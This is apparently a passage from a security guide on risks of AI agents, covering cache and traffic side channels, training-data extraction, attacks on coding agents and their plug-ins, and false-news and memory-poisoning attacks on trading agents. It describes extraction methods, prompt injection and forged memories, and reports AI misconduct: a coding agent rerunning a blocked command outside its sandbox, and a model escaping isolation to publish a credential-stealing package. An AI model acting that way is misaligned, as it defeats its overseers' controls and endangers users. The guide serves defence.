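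Some prompt caches leak information through response times. Vendors save the work a model has done on the beginning of a prompt, so a later prompt with the same beginning gets a faster answer. If all customers share one cache, a stranger can send a guessed text and learn from the response time whether someone else sent it recently. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu et al., 2025) statistically compared the delays for repeated prompts sent from different accounts and detected sharing between users at seven providers, including OpenAI. This method is impractical for guessing a long private document but may work for confirming a short or predictable text. A separate cache for each customer prevents this leak between customers, but the vendor then repeats more work, and colleagues who share an account can still test one another's prompts.

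### What a model recalls from training

A model can reproduce some passages of its training data word for word, especially passages that appear often. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began producing other text, and they compared this text with a large collection of web pages. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, some with personal contact details. OpenAI later blocked that prompt.

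Newer models also memorise training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. For the first Harry Potter novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the text nearly verbatim and Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 95.8% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. A famous novel appears many times in training data, so these rates are weak evidence of how much a model would reproduce of a memo that appeared there once.

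Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a company's own examples, carries a more direct risk because it may repeat the same small set of examples several times. The original model's publisher can make this worse by planting a backdoor in the model before the company fine-tunes it. Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* and extracted up to 76.3% of 5,000 training queries exactly in a realistic setting.

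The simplest control is to keep secrets out of training altogether. The company can store them in a searchable database and load only the documents that the current user may see. This adds a search to each request, and a model given documents may do worse than one trained on them. It also brings back the problem of EchoLeak, because whatever the search retrieves enters the context. Deleting a training file later is no substitute, since the model may still reproduce parts of it. (A trading model's memory of past markets causes a different problem, which affects backtests.)

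### What encrypted traffic reveals

Encryption hides the words in a message but not its size or when it was sent. Chat services usually send an answer a few tokens at a time, so someone watching the connection sees a series of packets whose sizes and timing depend on the answer. The watcher might run the office Wi-Fi or work for an internet provider.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tested how much encrypted traffic reveals about the topic of a question sent to a language model. They sent 28 models many versions of a question about money laundering, mixed with thousands of unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to pick out the money laundering questions from the encrypted traffic alone. The classifiers often scored above 98% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 100% is perfect.

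Because the sensitive topic would be rare in real traffic, the researchers also estimated performance with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. For many models, the classifier still found 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. A government could use these results to list people to investigate, though it would miss most of the conversations. The attack identifies a topic chosen in advance and doesn't recover the text. An earlier attack, described in *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss et al., 2024), used the lengths of individual tokens to reconstruct 29% of an assistant's responses.

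Vendors can add random padding, group tokens together or insert dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or found that each measure weakened the attack but none stopped it completely. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced defences by the time of publication. A customer can also turn off streaming so that the whole answer arrives at once, but the user waits longer and the total size and time remain visible. An encrypted tunnel hides the traffic from the office network, but whoever runs the far end of the tunnel can still see the same pattern.

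### What a trading agent gives away

A request to review a portfolio puts the account's positions into the model's context. Pending orders are more sensitive than positions, but only for a short time. Suppose a fund plans to buy a million shares at $20 and someone who learns of the plan buys first. If the price rises by ten cents before the fund trades, the leak costs the fund $100,000. A promise to delete logs after 30 days doesn't help, because the information has lost most of its value by then. The private investor's orders are too small to be worth trading ahead of, but a fraudster could still use a list of holdings and account numbers.

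A trading strategy keeps its value for longer. The agent's instructions may state which news it reacts to and how large a price fall triggers a sale. A competitor could copy these rules, and an attacker could write a false news story that just meets their conditions. Web searches can also reveal the agent's interest in a small company, since a news site can see that the same visitor repeatedly searches for it.

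Giving a vendor inside information, meaning confidential information that would affect a share price if it became public, may also breach a legal duty of confidence. If the agent saves the information in memory and later recommends a trade based on it, the firm could face an insider-trading inquiry even if nobody intended to misuse it. Ordinary office work can also cause disclosures. For example, UpGuard records a May 2026 disclosure by CB Financial Services, a banking group, that began with an employee who wanted to make slides cleaner.

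Firms can reduce how much confidential data the model receives. The software can give the model holdings as percentages and calculate the number of shares afterwards in ordinary code. It can also collect news on several hundred companies and select the relevant stories locally, so that its requests don't reveal which companies matter to the firm. However, without the size of a position, the model can't estimate whether selling it would move the price, and wider news collection costs more. The prompt also still contains the ticker symbols. Firms that can't accept this can run a model on their own computers and pay for the hardware, but the agent's web searches and orders still send data outside the firm. Firms need a separate agent for inside information, with its own memory and no ability to trade.

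### Running a canary test

A canary is a fake secret or record planted so that its appearance elsewhere reveals a leak. Roleke tested the coding agents Codex and Claude Code this way, planting realistic secrets in six software projects and logging everything the agents sent to OpenAI or Anthropic. When the prompt asked for help setting up the project, every agent sent at least one secret per project on every run. That prompt encourages agents to read configuration files, so the result does not measure how often secrets leak in ordinary work. The secrets also went to the model's vendor rather than to a thief. But the test shows how readily secrets enter an agent's context without any attack.

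A company can run a similar test on its own coding agent in an afternoon. It works in an isolated copy of the project and plants three different random values: one in a configuration file, one in an environment variable and one in an invented customer's record. They should look like real secrets but open nothing. All traffic goes through a logging proxy that can decrypt it. Before starting, the tester sends one of the values out by hand and checks that a search of the log finds it. If this step fails, a clean result later would mean nothing. The agent then does the same routine task 30 times, starting from a fresh copy each time, and the tester searches the log for each value, including in common encodings. Invented results might look like this:

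| Canary | Runs in which it reached the model's vendor | Runs in which it went anywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Environment variable | 4 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Customer record | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The value in the configuration file entered the context in most runs, so real keys should be kept in a broker instead of that file. The single result in the last column is more urgent. The tester should find the request in the log, identify where it was sent, and stop using the agent with real secrets until the cause is clear.

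The customer record did not appear in any of the 30 runs, but it could still appear in a later one. If the true chance of a leak per run is p, the chance of 30 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%, so the result is compatible with a leak in almost one run in ten. The upper limit on p is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so getting it below 1% takes about 300 clean runs. This limit applies only to the task tested, so leaks caused by a hostile web page need a separate test. A search for exact values also won't find data that has been paraphrased or captured in a screenshot.

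Canaries can stay in place after the test. A fake key can trigger an alarm when anyone tries to use it, and since no legitimate task needs it, false alarms should be rare. General detection rules cause many more false alarms. In June 2026, the security company Sophos found that AI agents were setting off its rules for credential access without any sign of malice. A company's own agent can also set off a canary by trying a key it has found, so whoever responds should check the agent's log first. A thief who copies the key but never uses it won't trigger the alarm.

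A fake pending order is a poor canary for the trading agent because the agent might act on it. An invented account nickname in the investor's notes is safer, with a different nickname for each place the notes are stored. If a nickname turns up in a stranger's message, the investor knows which copy leaked.

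## Securing coding agents and the plug-ins and packages they use

A coding agent can do more harm than leaking a key because it also runs commands, usually with all of the developer's access, and any plug-in it loads gets the same access. The software company Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code's plug-ins run without a sandbox, which would limit the files and connections they can use. The user approves only the installation. After that, a plug-in's instructions can call a command, which can start a script, which can contact an MCP server, all without asking the user again.

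The agent also takes direction from files that strangers wrote, such as a project's README, the introduction and set-up instructions that most repositories contain.

### One poisoned repository

*Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) describes an attack that the firm Forever Security demonstrated in October. The malicious project looks like a dull financial report. A developer downloads it and asks the coding assistant to set it up according to the README. The assistant offers a link to a page in the project. When the developer clicks it, a script in the page reads files elsewhere on the disk and sends them to the attacker, with no visible sign. On the researchers' machine, these files included SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and tokens for publishing packages. The assistant only did what the developer asked, so a filter that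 looks for hijacked behaviour would have had little to flag.

The failure was in the browser built into the coding tool. An ordinary browser stops web pages from running commands on the computer, stops local files from reading other files, and lets no page write its own address in the address bar. Vendors relaxed these rules so that their agents could preview projects and read open pages. Forever tested five products, and one of the rules failed in each. KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) gives the vendors' responses as they stood at the end of October:

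| Tool | What a page or file could do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Read any file on the computer | No fix. OpenAI told The Register that it was working on one |
| VS Code | Read any file on the computer | No fix. Microsoft declined the report |
| Claude Desktop | Read any file on the computer | Anthropic declined the report, then accepted another firm's a day later. Unclear whether it has fixed the flaw |
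| Cursor | Run a command after one key press | Fixed on 1 October, without a public notice |
| GitHub Copilot | Display a false web address | Fixed on 13 October, before Forever reported it |

Microsoft and Anthropic declined the reports because their tools first ask developers to confirm that they trust a project's folder. Gal Weizman of Forever replied that a coding agent is unusable without this confirmation, so everyone gives it, and "that prompt provides zero protection to the user". The products' design also counts against the vendors, because both confined a local page to its project folder and the attack worked by having a background script escape that limit. A developer who trusts one folder has not agreed to expose the whole disk. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and benefits from alarm about them, but KIberblick judged its technical account clear enough to follow.

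### Old editor features

Built-in browsers are new, but features that code editors have had for years can do similar damage. In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a collection of more than 30 flaws in AI-assisted editors and their extensions. According to The Hacker News, 24 of the flaws have identifiers in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. There are fewer distinct attacks, because the same attack often worked on several products and received an identifier for each. Three attacks account for ten of the identifiers.

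The attacks share a pattern in which planted text steers the model, the agent makes a tool call that needs no approval, and a legitimate editor feature causes the harm. In one attack, the agent edits a settings file to replace the editor's code-checking program with the attacker's program, which the editor then runs. The user didn't have to click anything because the agents could, by default, change files inside the project without asking, and editors keep some of their settings there.

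Another attack steals data by having the agent read a confidential file and then write a new file that gives a web address for its format description. The editor fetches the description automatically, and the request carries the data to the attacker, much as the image request did in EchoLeak.

Marzouk found at least one working attack on every AI editor he tested. He blames vendors for assuming that years-old features were safe, though nobody had designed them for an agent that an attacker might manipulate. Anthropic responded to two of the attacks on Claude Code with a security warning.

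### Plug-ins that change after review

A company can review a plug-in before installing it, but the publisher may change it later. Marketplaces therefore allow a plug-in to be pinned to one commit by its hash, a 40-character string computed from the commit's contents. Any change to the code produces a different hash, so a pinned plug-in should remain the version the company reviewed.

On 17 September 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* reported that this protection had failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned commit but did not check that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plug-in's repository could name a branch (a named line of development) after the commit's hash. Git, the program that fetches the code, then chose the branch, and the agent reported a clean installation of the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a variant of this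 flaw. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) adds that Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace an installed plug-in without any action by the user.

Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes a one-line fix that compares the fetched plug-in's hash with the pin and stops if they differ. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 in June, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. When AIR published, Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no mention of the fix in Anthropic's release notes and no CVE identifier for the flaw. A company that relies on release notes or CVE alerts to decide what to update would probably have missed the fix.

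The attack requires control of the plug-in's repository, for example through a maintainer's stolen login. The branch trick also fails for plug-ins hosted on GitHub, which rejects branch names that look like hashes. AIR calls the flaw the agent ecosystem's first supply-chain vulnerability, but it had already reported the hijacking of 925 skills (bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task) through the repositories behind them. AIR also has a commercial interest, since it sells a firewall that checks skills and plug-ins (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*).

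Estimates of how common malicious skills are depend on what researchers count. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk that found 13.4% of skills had at least one critical issue, a category that includes exposed secrets as well as malware. A later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed only 157 as malicious, about 0.16%, and one attacker had made more than half of those.

### Packages, including ones that do not exist

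Packages carry the same risk as plug-ins, since installing one often runs its publisher's code. Trent recounts an intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September. An attacker took over a developer's active session with a coding assistant, and the assistant recommended a malicious Python package. Once installed, the package stole access tokens and source code. The attacker then released a worm that spread to about 100 internal repositories at the developer's company.

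Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register the missing name and publish malware under it, a practice known as slopsquatting. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) checked 199,840 pieces of Python and JavaScript code from five leading 2026 models against the live package registries. Of the packages the models mentioned, 3.6–5.0% did not exist, about the same as for commercial models in 2024. Models with downloadable weights did much worse in 2024 but have since caught up.

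All five models invented the same 104 names, which helps an attacker who has to guess in advance what a model will suggest. Somebody registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months, and names on a list that the researchers had accidentally made public did not attract noticeably more registrations than the rest. Multiplying that 1% by the share of package mentions that are invented suggests that four or five in every 10,000 mentions would lead to an invented name registered in that period, assuming that often-repeated names attract no more registrations than rare ones. Not every registration is malicious, but at least 23 of the suggested names had hosted malware before the registries removed it, and somebody registered another with malware after the tests.

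*Names Can Hurt* (2026) gives a much higher figure for coding models that run on a user's own computer, with 21.7% of 823 package recommendations flagged as invented. This figure is broader because it includes real packages whose registry entries looked suspicious, which make up about half of the flagged names. One name, `pil`, accounts for 36 of the 179 flags. Programmers write "PIL" in their code to use an image package registered as Pillow, so the models may have confused two real names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* dropped 26 entries from its earlier list because of similar mismatches. This confusion is still dangerous if an attacker owns the name the model recommends.

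In one case, a model published the malware itself. According to Trent, Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude Mythos 5 had reached the real internet during a security exercise because the isolation had failed. The set-up instructions mentioned a Python package that did not exist. The model wrote the package, included code to steal credentials, and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

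Packages without malware can also be a security risk. Tencent (2026), which offers a plug-in that checks an agent's choices before they take effect, warns that attackers can study which packages a particular model tends to choose for a task, then exploit known flaws in those packages or try to compromise them.

### Security flaws in the code an agent writes

Coding agents may write vulnerable software even when nobody is attacking them. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gave six leading agents 450 programming tasks derived from 150 real vulnerabilities. The tasks described what the code should do without mentioning security, and hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether it was secure. Depending on the agent, 73.6–91.3% of the solutions worked. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, wrote working, secure code in only 25.1% of the tasks, and the others did so in 16.4–24.7%.

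These figures imply that between 66% and 73% of Claude Fable 5's working solutions failed a security test. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (December 2025) found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the working code that agents produced on its benchmark, SusVibes. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a third test, with 105 C and C++ tasks, where the best combination of agent and model produced code that was both correct and secure 23.8% of the time. The tasks differ too much to establish a trend, but nothing in these results suggests that newer models have solved the problem. A study cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) compared models directly and found that 45% of code samples failed security tests and that newer and larger models did no better.

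All 450 tasks come from places where people had already made a serious mistake, so the benchmark is weak evidence of how often everyday code is insecure. *Securing AI-Generated Code* also cites an analysis of 7,703 files on GitHub attributed to AI tools. Python files had the highest rate of weaknesses, with 12.1% containing at least one recognised type. The analysis may understate the problem because it counts only detectable weaknesses.

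Asking a coding agent for secure code does not reliably produce it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, notes that most working solutions in the SusVibes benchmark were insecure even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. It also describes an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

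### A working procedure

The software company with the coding agent can reduce these risks in six steps, starting with the moment a developer opens somebody else's project.

1. Open unknown repositories in a disposable environment, such as a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that contains no real credentials and that the developer deletes afterwards. Forever's file theft would then have found nothing worth stealing, provided that the editor and its browser also ran inside the machine. Some set-ups run only the commands there and leave the editor on the developer's own computer. Deleting the machine also removes malware that hides in a coding tool's settings and survives when the developer uninstalls the package, as relatives of the worm in Mandiant's case do. The agent must not be able to switch the isolation off. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command in Forever's test, the agent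 ran it again without the sandbox, although nothing on the page had told it to. This step costs some set-up time for each project, and developers lose their usual tools and logins while they work there.

2. Disable automatic execution. That means no start-up commands from a project's files, no unapproved changes to editor settings and no automatic plug-in updates. These restrictions would have stopped IDEsaster's attacks through settings files and the no-click version of Plugin4Shell. They would also have stopped a separate flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI, which ran commands from a project's MCP configuration at start-up without asking. The cost is more approval requests, and people who see too many of them approve everything. It is better to block changes to settings files outright and let the agent edit ordinary source code freely. The agent program itself should keep updating, since that is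 how the fix for Plugin4Shell reached users.

3. Verify the hash of what was actually installed. For a plug-in fetched with Git, the command `git rev-parse HEAD` prints the hash of the commit now in the folder, and a short script can compare it with the pin. This would have caught Plugin4Shell in all four agents. A stricter version records a hash of every file at the time of review and recomputes them each time the agent loads the plug-in, which also reveals later changes on the disk. The script is cheap. The larger cost is that somebody has to review every update before changing the pin, and a matching hash is no help if the reviewer missed malicious code in the first place.

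4. Keep an approved list of plug-ins, MCP servers and packages. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* describes a setting, new in November 2026, that stops Copilot users from adding MCP servers and other extensions except through plug-ins or the company's managed settings. It does not restrict where the plug-ins come from. That takes a second setting, and both are off until an administrator turns them on. For packages, the company can run its own registry and let the agent install only from there, so an invented name leads to an error instead of a stranger's code. The registry can also hold back new releases for a few days. Even a one-day wait would have kept out the package that Claude Mythos 5 published. Approval takes staff time and delays work, and urgent security fixes need an exception to the waiting period. A list of approved names would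 not have stopped Plugin4Shell, which replaced the code of plug-ins that companies had already approved.

5. Give build jobs separate credentials. A build job is an automated process that tests or packages the code after a change, and some now include an agent that sorts bug reports or labels proposed changes. PromptPwnd, a group of flaws that The Hacker News covered alongside IDEsaster, let planted text steer such agents into using the job's privileged tools. The attack on Cline's releases began in a similar way. A job that reads text from outsiders should hold a token that can only read and comment, while a different job, with no language model in it, holds the token for releases. Planted text could then produce a misleading comment but not a release. Red Hat points to a related mistake, which is loading another project's build scripts by branch name instead of by a fixed version. Each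 build then runs whatever is on that branch, often with deployment keys and cloud passwords within reach. Separate credentials are more work to issue and replace, and releases take longer when they have to pass through another job.

6. Review and scan the code that the agent writes. A scanner can check every change for known types of weakness, while a person reads the parts that handle logins, payments or input from outsiders. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* argues that such reviews should be mandatory. They cost skilled people's time, and scanners raise false alarms. Reviewers also tend to trust generated code too much, and one who only confirmed that a feature worked would have accepted most of the insecure solutions in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. Specific security tests help here. For example, a test can log in as one customer and try to open another customer's record. Somebody has to write a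 test like this for each sensitive feature, but it then runs after every change and does not depend on a reviewer noticing the flaw.

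## Protecting trading agents from false information

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost $136.5 billion in value in three minutes, according to a Reuters estimate cited in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The Associated Press (2013) issued a correction at 1:12, and prices soon recovered. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* adds that the message never appeared on the agency's own news wire, so anyone who compared the two had a reason to doubt it.

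An earlier hoax would have been harder to catch by checking for a second outlet. In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a former employee of the press-release distributor Internet Wire, emailed his old employer a fake release in the name of Emulex, a Californian technology firm. In it he claimed that Emulex's chief executive had resigned, that the firm was lowering its reported earnings, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, was investigating. Several news organisations republished the release the next day, so a trader who looked for a second outlet would have found one. According to the SEC's *Mark S. Jakob*, 2.3 million shares changed hands in the following 16 minutes and the price fell by almost $61. The SEC (2000) put the temporary loss of market value at $2.2 billion.

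A trading agent can make the same mistake while following its instructions perfectly, because information injection gives it false evidence rather than an instruction it could refuse. Its only error is about a fact it cannot observe.

### What one invented sentence can do

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, measured how often an attacker who can only post publicly changes a trading agent's decisions. They tested a small trend-following agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2024. For each decision, the agent receives prices, technical indicators (statistics computed from past prices), its current position and a block of news. It responds with buy, sell or hold and a number of shares. Wang and Saxena recorded its decision on the genuine news, then added an invented item and counted a success if the action or the number of shares changed. Across 15 American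 stocks and about 10,000 decisions, false information succeeded in 62% of attempts and injected instructions in 14%.

That contrast is slightly overstated, because a quarter of the injected instructions tried to misuse tools, which this agent doesn't have. Excluding those instructions, the rate is 16%. Chance doesn't explain the changes, since none of 150 decisions changed when the researchers repeated them without adding anything.

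| What the attacker posts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A concrete event, such as an arrest | 79.1% |
| A panel of invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A few selected indicators, with a request to decide on them alone | 52.5% |
| A vague change of mood about the stock | 50.7% |

The fourth row includes a request, so it is partly prompt injection. The first row is the most worrying because two false reports of about 30 words each, one about an arrested chief executive and one about a finance chief who resigned after admitting to inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten runs. On the three stocks tested, a false report had the same effect when it was buried among as many as 240 other headlines, but those headlines were general market news and none contradicted the claim.

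The wording of a false report mattered as much as its claim. When Wang and Saxena removed the source from the arrest report ("federal investigators", or a mention of a trading halt), the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Removing the urgency ("BREAKING", "this morning") had the same effect, and adding "unconfirmed reports suggest" cut success by 60–80%. They tested each report on a single stock with five runs per wording, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. This finding is also of little use to a defender, because an attacker can easily add a source, and an agent that ignored urgent, attributed reports would miss real events.

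The attacks' success also depended on what the agent was about to do. The invented indicators changed 91% of its hold decisions but only 12% of its buy decisions, because the real indicators already supported buying in those cases. Telling the agent to trade conservatively stopped all attacks from succeeding on three stocks it would otherwise have left alone, but attacks still succeeded 70% of the time on two stocks it was about to buy.

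In these experiments the false item stood at the end of the context under a label that marked it as adversarial. For a more realistic test, Wang and Saxena put it at the top of the feed as an ordinary headline. They used the 12 strongest event reports on three stocks:

| Model | Labelled | Blended into the feed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
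| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

A buyer who saw only the labelled results would have thought Claude was immune. The test changed the item's label and position together, so it cannot show which one caused the difference in results.

Larger models resisted only some of the attacks. Invented indicators never worked on GPT-4o, which could compare them with the real ones, but false reports of concrete events succeeded in 93% of attempts. GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, changed its decision in 45% of attempts with five of the strongest attacks, compared with 44% for GPT-4o. It ignored the false events on two stocks where it held no position, but the invented indicators worked 60% of the time. This check covered five stocks with three runs each. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the study did not include the leading models of late 2026.

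Most of the evidence therefore comes from a small, older model. The measure of success also counts any changed decision, including those the attacker did not want. However, where a report was meant to push decisions in a particular direction, 87% of the changed decisions went that way.

Once the agent already owned a stock, attacks changed 0% of its decisions, because it was going to sell with or without fake news calling for a sale. This result doesn't show that the agent can resist false news. For an investor who worries about a forced sale, Wang and Saxena's earlier test is more relevant, in which three models sold an entire position because of one fake headline.

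A successful attack typically led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in buying power. The effect on the owner's money depended on the market. In a two-month replay on six stocks, a sustained campaign of false good news left the account $1,309 better off on average than without the attack, because prices happened to rise. Even so, the account's worst drawdown grew by 7.9 percentage points. A campaign of false bad news cost the owner $309.

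### Edits to genuine news

Anyone who reads the feed can see an invented report, but readers cannot see the changes that Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) made to real headlines in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*. One method replaces Latin letters in a company's name with Cyrillic letters that look the same. Software treats them as different characters, so the trading system fails to connect the headline with the stock. The other method adds words such as "losses and layoffs" that the model reads but the web page's code hides from people using a browser.

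The target was an automated system that combined a price forecast with a language model's score of how positive each headline was. It traded ten large American stocks in a replay of 14 months and returned 19.2% without interference. The researchers then altered the headlines about one stock on one day, and repeated this for every stock and every day with news. With FinBERT, a small language model for financial text, the look-alike letters broke the connection for 99% of headlines and lowered the final return by 3.7 percentage points on average. Hidden text reversed the score of 66% of headlines and lowered the return by 3.2 points.

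In the worst case, altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024 reduced the system's return by 17.7 points. The paper's summary describes this as a loss of annual return, but the figure covers all 14 months. Both methods produced the same loss, most likely because either edit made the system miss one trade on which much of its later profit depended. An alteration can also help the system by chance, and in one case the look-alike letters raised the return by 4.6 points.

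OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, still recognised the company in 88% of the altered headlines, compared with 50% for GPT-5 and under 1% for FinBERT. On unaltered news, though, the system earned less with o3 than with FinBERT (16.8% against 19.2%).

Small visible edits to news can also change a trading agent's decisions. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rewrites genuine Bitcoin news with a changed number, date, cause or trend. It discards versions that a detector flags and favours the kinds of edit that have changed the agent's decisions before. Over 60 days in 2023, it changed 16 of 60 decisions (26.67%). The program also inserts a psychological bias, such as overconfidence, into the agent's instructions, which requires more access than posting does. Without that step, it changed 14 decisions.

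Liu and colleagues also tried a defence that gave the agent a summary of recent prices and of what had followed similar periods in the past. With this summary, the attack changed 11 decisions instead of 16. The improvement is small, and prices are an unreliable check on news. In both hoaxes the price fell because people believed the lie, so a trader who checked the latest price would have found support for the lie.

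Before language models, researchers mostly attacked trading models that took only numbers as input. In some of that work, the attacker placed orders to distort the order book (the list of waiting buy and sell orders) so that a model would forecast wrongly. A review that Rizvani and colleagues cite found only six papers on manipulated trading systems among about 7,000 from 2013 to 2023. Placing orders requires money and a brokerage account, which an attacker doesn't need to publish a false post.

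### Whether more agents help

Some developers divide the work among several agents, hoping that one will catch another's mistake. Wang and Saxena compared three such layouts with a single agent on eight stocks. False information changed 75% of the single agent's decisions.

| Layout | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, who reports to a trader | 28% |
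| Star | Three analysts report to an aggregator, who reports to a trader | 9% |
| Debate | Three analysts discuss for two rounds, then a trader decides | 74% |

The debate gave almost no protection because discussion turned the invented claim into an apparent consensus. In the star arrangement, the claim still appeared in an intermediate agent's output in every run, but the trader received a hedged summary and usually did not act on it.

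Wang and Saxena measured the star's false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly blocks, at about zero on ordinary news, which led to a trade on only one of the eight stocks. They did not test whether the star reacts to a true report of an arrest. Its analysts all read the same feed and could not tell a true report from a false one, so the star would presumably ignore most true reports too.

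Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found that no layout of trading agents was safe in general. They tested five assets over the first quarter of 2026 and counted an attack as successful only when the decision changed to the one the attacker wanted. Three analyst agents read prices, social media and news, and the attacker corrupted one of them. With GPT-4.1, a majority vote among the analysts let through 0.7% of false news meant to cause a sale, but 44.2% of attempts to cause a purchase. On 44.6% of the days in question, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying, so the misled analyst only had to supply the second vote. With two corrupted analysts, the success rate rose to 68.7%. A single decision agent that combined the three reports let through more attempts to cause a sale than the majority vote did (5.6%), but fewer attempts to cause a purchase (23.6%).

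Their results also qualify the contrast between false information and injected instructions. In a version with four specialised roles, instructions hidden in social posts succeeded in 24–30% of attempts and false news in 19–22%. The difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that trading agents can ignore prompt injection.

The most successful attack in the study required access to the system itself. The attacker placed text claiming the authority to suspend risk controls in the final agent's input, which produced the attacker's intended decision more than 95% of the time. A typical successful attack still left the final value of a $100,000 portfolio unchanged, and the average loss was $43 per attempt. Many of the changed decisions cost nothing, such as an order to sell a stock that the account did not hold.

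### False memories and false positions

A false memory can affect every later decision a trading agent makes, while a false headline usually affects only a few. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng et al., 2025) describes an attack on ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. An ElizaOS agent keeps one memory for all its users and platforms. The attacker sends it a Discord message containing a forged conversation history, formatted like the agent's own records, with an instruction to send transfers to the attacker's address. The agent answers a harmless question at the end of the message and stores the whole message. When a different user later asks the agent on X to send some cryptocurrency, the software loads the forged history into the context, and the agent makes an irreversible transfer to the attacker.

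This attack is prompt injection through the agent's memory, and it defeated warnings in the agent's instructions that had stopped a simpler attack. Patlan and colleagues then built a benchmark of cryptocurrency tasks. The best model they tested resisted almost all instructions planted in tool results, but planted memories still succeeded in 55.1% of attempts. Fine-tuning a smaller model on examples of memory attacks cut their success rate from 85.1% to 1.7%. That result covers 121 attacks on single-step tasks, and brokerage customers usually cannot retrain the model. The researchers also call for integrity checks on stored context, which don't depend on the choice of model.

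In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave trading agents false information about their own accounts. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded Nasdaq-100 shares in a replay of one October. In one experiment, the researchers added invented trades to the file where the agent kept its positions. An agent that chose its own tools then earned 1.9% instead of 7.8%.

In another experiment, researchers falsified the holdings that the agent read before each decision, while a separate log kept the true ones. An agent that followed fixed steps was always shown that it owned shares, so it kept selling. It could sell shares it didn't own because the simulation allowed short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Prices rose, and the account ended at $1,929, a loss of 61%. The agent that chose its own tools was always shown a holding of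 zero and kept buying more of the same stock. It earned 9.8%, more than without the attack, because the stock went up, so an owner who watched only the returns could have missed the attack.

### Why a filter on the text is not enough

A filter that reads each news item and blocks the fakes would be the simplest defence. Wang and Saxena argue that it cannot work well if the text is all it sees. Write D = 1 when the filter blocks an item. A true and a false report of an arrest can contain the same words, and the filter must then treat them alike. If convincing fakes and real breaking news share the same mix of features, it follows that

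P(D = 1 | fake) = P(D = 1 | real)

A filter that blocks 90% of such fakes also blocks 90% of the real reports, which the owner wanted the agent to act on.

The argument depends on how closely false news resembles true news. Many fakes are clumsy, and a filter can remove those with little downside. Wang and Saxena's experiment on wording supports the resemblance, although they did not test a filter on a mixture of true and false news. But attackers can make their fakes more convincing by testing them. When Liu and colleagues switched off the step that discards detectable or far-fetched edits, their program's success rate fell from 26.67% to 18.33%. Stronger defences need information from outside the text.

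### One headline through six checks

Suppose the private investor's agent holds 300 shares of Halden, a fictional maker of medical instruments, at $20 each. At 10:02 the agent's feed delivers a post from an investors' forum: "BREAKING: Federal investigators arrest Halden chief executive, trading halted."

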